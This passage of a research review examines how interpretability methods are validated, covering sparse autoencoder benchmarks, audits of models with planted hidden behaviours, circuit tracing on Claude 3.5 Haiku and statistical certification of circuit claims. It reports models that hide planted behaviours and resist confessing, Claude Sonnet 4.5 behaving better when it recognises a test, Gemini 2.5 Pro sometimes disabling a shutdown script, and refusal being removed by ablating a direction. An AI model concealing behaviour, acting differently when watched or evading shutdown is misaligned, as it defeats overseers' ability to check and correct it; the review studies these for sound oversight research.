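| Interpretability | Whether a language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
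| Causal editing | Whether changing features alters one fact and leaves related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" baseline behind most of these near-ties had to keep each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. That leaves up to 36% of the direction's squared length free to change, and the part of the autoencoder that decides when a feature is active could learn freely. When the team raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves only about 10% free, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68, so the directions' freedom to change does not seem to explain most of that score. Across layers and models, fully trained autoencoders still scored significantly higher than the baseline in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the gaps are too small for a good score to show that an autoencoder has found the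 model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues call their result a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

They conclude that TopK's success with invented features was an artifact of the simplified setup, because partly random versions of TopK did about as well as the trained version on real activations. That may be true, but it goes further than the evidence, because a tie can't show that TopK's dictionary is bad if the measures can't tell good dictionaries from bad ones.

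In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used SynthSAEBench to check whether versions of the standard measures correctly ranked 35 trained autoencoders of varying quality and a perfect one built from the true features. One measure, spurious correlation removal, tests whether deleting certain features removes a bias from a classifier. At its usual setting, the perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting, and on a real language model some of its scores got worse as training went on. Chanin recommends abandoning both measures.

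Sparse probing correlated best with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features, at up to 0.87. But it has trouble separating good autoencoders from very good ones. On its easiest tasks, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99, though their true recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check the interpretability and causal editing measures against known features, because both require real language.

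Testing evaluation measures may be the most convincing use of synthetic testbeds so far, because it requires less realism than the other uses. If a measure gives a low score to an answer known to be correct, there is little reason to trust it on a frontier model. Passing the test, as sparse probing does, justifies only some trust.

### Flaws planted in language models

Researchers can plant a flaw in a full-sized language model by further training, then test whether someone else can find it. They know what they trained the model to do, but not how its weights do it. Finding the flaw therefore confirms a claim about the model's behaviour or training, and only indirectly supports any account of its mechanism.

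Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* outlines an exercise of this kind that Anthropic ran. A red team deliberately gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several blue teams tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but Amodei does not compare teams with and without the tools, so we can't tell from his account whether the tools were necessary.

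Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that researchers had finetuned (trained further) on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the subject of the finetuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. Adding the difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled the finetuning data. For instance, a model finetuned to express a love of cats answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text that mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

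Minder and colleagues then had an AI agent guess what each model had been trained on. When the agent could see the activation differences and ask the models five questions, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. A simple method using activations usually found the known answer, which is good evidence that activations can reveal things that conversation doesn't.

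The traces seem to come from the way researchers make these models. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can do better by keeping that subject active all the time. Ordinary chat training, which uses varied material, left little or no trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents' average grade no longer exceeded the one given for identifying the broad subject. In one of the models, mixing also weakened the false facts that the training was supposed to implant. A method that finds a flaw planted by narrow finetuning may therefore be detecting traces of the finetuning, and it could miss a similar flaw that arose in ordinary training.

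For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The team also trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method. An AI investigator then examined each model with various tools and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

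With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings of texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that use the model's internals helped mainly on the models trained on documents with the milder method against confession, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the models trained on conversations, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit anywhere. One would expect this pattern if earlier successes had depended partly on easy targets. However, Sheshadri and colleagues did not include the comparison of activations before and after finetuning, so their results do not show whether those traces survive in the harder models.

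The success rates also depend on the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about the hidden behaviour without improving the final guesses, because the investigator rarely used the tool, mistook noise for signal or failed to draw the right conclusion. Their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might get considerably more out of the same tools.

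## Tests on models trained in the ordinary way

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a commercial model to compare theirs against, so they can only test whether an explanation correctly predicts what happens when they change the model's internals. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt of this kind on a commercial model. It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. Haiku was less capable than larger models of the time, but far closer to the frontier than GPT-2 small.

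### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the line "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model using the method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They kept the original model's attention patterns and replaced its multilayer perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce the perceptrons' outputs using 30 million interpretable features. The team then drew an attribution graph, which shows the features that led to a particular token and how strongly each one promoted the next. In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, which combine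 with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the team treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They finalized their labels for the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features on the Dallas prompt with the California features from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

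The Sacramento result is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect it. But the result doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the memorised link.

However, some of the apparent confirmation is automatic. The team's technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so before that layer the direct effects necessarily match the graph. After that layer, the graph can be wrong in a more serious way, because a chain of features might exist in the replacement model but not in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues call this "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change to "Sacramento".

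*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, lists "proxy fidelity", or whether a substitute network works the same way as the original, as an open problem. Two networks can produce the same output by different algorithms, so a substitute may contain circuits that the original lacks. It may also lack circuits that the original has, which is worse for safety because researchers could search the substitute for a deceptive circuit, find none, and wrongly conclude that the original has none either.

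Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their most consistent finding was that these mechanisms are complex, and describing them faithfully apparently requires "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly cite this to support their view. But the claim about Texas concerns only a small part of that graph, and the team could test it without describing the rest. The team says that finding no problem in a model with such methods should only very modestly reduce suspicion that the model is dangerous.

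### Many circuits for one behaviour

The Dallas experiments tested one explanation. Unlike Méloux and colleagues' work on an XOR network, they did not count the rival explanations that would also have passed. Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models also have many rival circuits for one behaviour, but the studies reach different conclusions about how much this matters.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports tests of five Pythia models on a copying task. After a sequence like A B C D ... A B C, the model has to output D. For each model, the researchers used ACDC to find three circuits for each of four ranges of word frequency and three for a mixed control group, which gave 75 circuits in total. Even repeated searches on the same range of words gave different circuits. Two such circuits shared about 80% of their combined connections in the smallest model, and fewer than 40% in the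 largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

These differences hardly affected what the circuits did. Connections found for only one range of words helped 81% to 97% as much on the other ranges. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and confirmed that their tests could tell the rules apart. They conclude that ACDC draws from a family of interchangeable circuits. If they are right, a circuit can copy the token without being the only one that does. The researchers did not check for differences between word positions or between features inside a component.

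The study also found that a common way of scoring circuits can inflate their measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including connections that are not in the circuit.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would produce the same account. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the way of disabling parts of the model, and the score, and took every option from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle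 or late layers.

Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a widespread circuit in the early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small circuit in the late layers. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but not reliably enough for a legal filing.

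Mahale also disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits agreed on which sentences they got right barely more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections out of a possible 32,491, and the smallest circuits were right 51% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing between two names. Circuits that guess can't agree better than chance, and nobody should accept them as explanations anyway. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa means only that their few errors fell on different sentences. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by contrast, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy.

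The two studies could both be right, because one kept the method and changed the words, while the other mostly changed the method. A single method may keep finding the same computation in different connections, while different methods may identify different parts of the model. Mahale's result covers only one model and one task, but an earlier study supports it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) found that, when tested more precisely, the name circuit of Wang and colleagues was much less faithful than they had reported.

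There is also some direct evidence of a gap between built and trained networks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied the same formal tests to six circuits from the literature. Circuits hard-coded into a model matched the ideal criteria, but circuits discovered in trained models did so only to varying degrees.

### How many interventions a claim needs

None of this tells a researcher how much testing is enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, derive a minimum. To certify a claim, in their sense, is to keep intervening until the evidence is strong enough that the risk of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit. On average this takes at least

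log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. The symbol α is the acceptable risk of error. D*, the "information distance", measures how easily experiments can tell the real network apart from the most similar network in which the claim would be false. More exactly, it is the average evidence per intervention against that closest rival when the experimenter chooses the interventions as well as possible. If no available experiment can separate the two, D* is zero and no amount of data will help.

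Suppose α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01. The evidence then has to favour the claim by about 20 to 1 (1/0.05), which is about 3.0 on a natural logarithmic scale. Each intervention adds 0.01 on this scale on average, so the test needs about 300 interventions.

For circuits, He and colleagues use a swap. They run the model on the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, but replace the outputs of some heads at the last word with those from a version in which Mary gives the drink. The swap succeeds if the model now prefers "John". The claim "three heads suffice" then means that some set of three heads succeeds on more than, say, 90% of sentence pairs. If the best set really succeeds on 94%, its information distance is

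0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01,

which is the case just worked out. If it succeeds on only 91%, D* falls to about 0.0006 and the minimum rises above 5,000. The cost grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold.

Researchers more often test their candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and read off the scores. In simulations by He and colleagues on GPT-2 small and five similar models, this method accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is probably because the method scores many sets of heads on the same prompts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Claims that are further from the truth are easier to reject. The certificates of He and colleagues accepted none of the near-threshold false claims in 3,600 simulated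 audits.

The team then tried the approach on seven openly available models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models had to complete the name sentences, recall a country's capital or answer multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the team used a search to propose sets of heads and a pilot to estimate how well they worked. Before the first live intervention, it registered its claims and the number of interventions it expected each to need. It audited 223 claims that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, is enough for the task. It certified 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each.

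The ratio of 220 to 223 is weak evidence of how often interpretability claims are true, because the team registered only claims that the pilot already supported. It is more impressive that every certified set passed again on fresh prompts and that 89% of the costs fell within the predicted range. A researcher could use these cost predictions to decide whether a claim is worth testing.

A certificate does not establish what the heads compute. Swapping their outputs shows that they carry the answer at the last word, but not how earlier parts of the model computed it. Three heads could pass the test by copying a name or by doing something else that favours it. The guarantee also holds only for prompts like those in the test, which for the GPT-2 models came from 12 templates.

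A certificate also doesn't show that the set is the only one that works. This is partly why certification is practical, since one good set makes the claim true even if others exist. Showing that no smaller set would work takes many more interventions, because the experimenter must rule out every smaller set. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers did enough of this to establish the exact number of heads needed in 6 of 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family recalled capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed exactly two heads and the other two needed exactly three each.

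The same method works for a safety mechanism. In five models, between 120 and 200 interventions were enough to certify that, with some direction removed from its activations, the model refuses fewer than 10% of harmful requests. The models refused at most 1.4% with that direction removed, compared with 65% to 91% before. Again, this certifies only that some direction has this effect, and others might have it too.

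None of the models tested was a frontier model. The mathematics does not depend on a model's size, and He and colleagues note that features could take the place of heads. But the amount of work required depends on D*, which they have not estimated for any frontier model.

### Whether partial evidence is enough

Some interpretability researchers reply to the skeptics that they don't need a verified account of a whole model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why the Google DeepMind team he leads gave up complete reverse engineering as its goal. The team now measures its work on proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for a real safety goal.

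The essay's main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more capable model than Haiku. Its rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They learned that the original score was misleading without having to explain the rest of the model. But the rise alone doesn't show that they had identified the pattern correctly, since disrupting the model in other ways might also make it misbehave more.

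Proxy tasks can also refute an explanation. The DeepMind team predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that the team learned far more from such tasks than from improving reconstruction scores. The paper also holds work on toy models, GPT-2 small and models with planted flaws to a higher standard, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. This concedes much of the skeptics' point about artificial tests.

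Some investigations do not require examining a model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, the team read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. They changed the prompt to give the shutdown instruction priority, and the model always complied.

The pragmatic position leaves open the possibility of verifying full explanations. The essay says that near-complete reverse engineering feels far out of reach, but that the team can't rule out success with more time and investment. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, goes further and describes the most ambitious vision as "probably dead". In that interview, Nanda calls for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

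One reader objected to the shift in the comments, arguing that scientists rarely know in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton could not have justified his work by its effects over ten years. Another, apparently Hendrycks, welcomed the essay's candour and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The essay supports the advice in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* to stop betting on full reverse engineering. It gives less support to the article's verdict on the field's record, since it also lists cases where partial understanding helped.

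*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of false confidence. If researchers examine 30% of a model's computation and find no deceptive circuit, they may report that the model has none, although one could be in the other 70%. The survey recommends stating what the analysis covered, for example "no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of scores". This is sensible advice, but the 30% example assumes that researchers can measure how much of a model's computation they have examined, and the survey does not say how.

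The survey also describes an "ambitious" school, which still seeks complete understanding, either through full and faithful circuits or by designing networks to be interpretable. This work still relies on a finite number of experiments, and rival explanations may fit all the results. The survey's example is a series of studies of small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of clock arithmetic. Researchers explained the algorithm in 2023, others called that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and a third team found in 2025 that both were incomplete. A skeptic can take this as a warning about any explanation that currently looks settled, but it also shows that researchers can find the gaps in each other's explanations, at least in small networks.

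To make claims easier to compare, the survey proposes judging them on five dimensions:

- whether the importance that a method assigns to each part matches the effect of intervening on it;
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- whether the result is stable when irrelevant details change;
- whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- whether people can understand and use the explanation.

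Evidence on one dimension can be of very little use for judging another. He et al. give strong evidence that certain heads are sufficient, but this doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain. The Dallas experiments tested causes in a production model, while Mahale's study measured stability in a much older one. The survey describes its framework as a starting point, acknowledges that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and leaves open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

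### What outsiders cannot check

For most frontier models, only the developer can run experiments like these. People can easily confuse this obstacle with the claim that nobody could know how the model works, and the information distance helps distinguish the two.

He and colleagues built two networks of four units each, one with feedback loops and one without, that respond to inputs in exactly the same way after a fixed delay. If an experimenter can only set the input and read the output at that delay, D* is zero and no number of trials will distinguish the networks. Recording one particular internal unit as well would let the experimenter favour the right network by 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

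An outsider who can only send prompts to a frontier model may be in the first position. Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so anyone can look for flaws in the reasoning. But only someone with access to the model's internals can repeat the California swap. Publishing the weights would give outsiders that access.

A less drastic arrangement might also work for some claims. The certificates of He and colleagues use only a record of which interventions succeeded. An auditor could in principle choose the prompts and heads, have the developer run the interventions, and receive only the outcomes, but would have to trust that the developer had run them. Partial access can also provide too little data to identify a mechanism. In another four-unit network, very different mechanisms produced identical data when a single unit was left unrecorded, however many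 times the experimenters repeated the measurement.

Developers face a different obstacle, the amount of computing required. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and doing so for frontier models "remains intractable". Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a developer can use the method on a production model, though perhaps not on its largest one. Many current models also send each token through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. Changing an activation may change which experts run later, which makes it harder to tell what the activation itself was doing.
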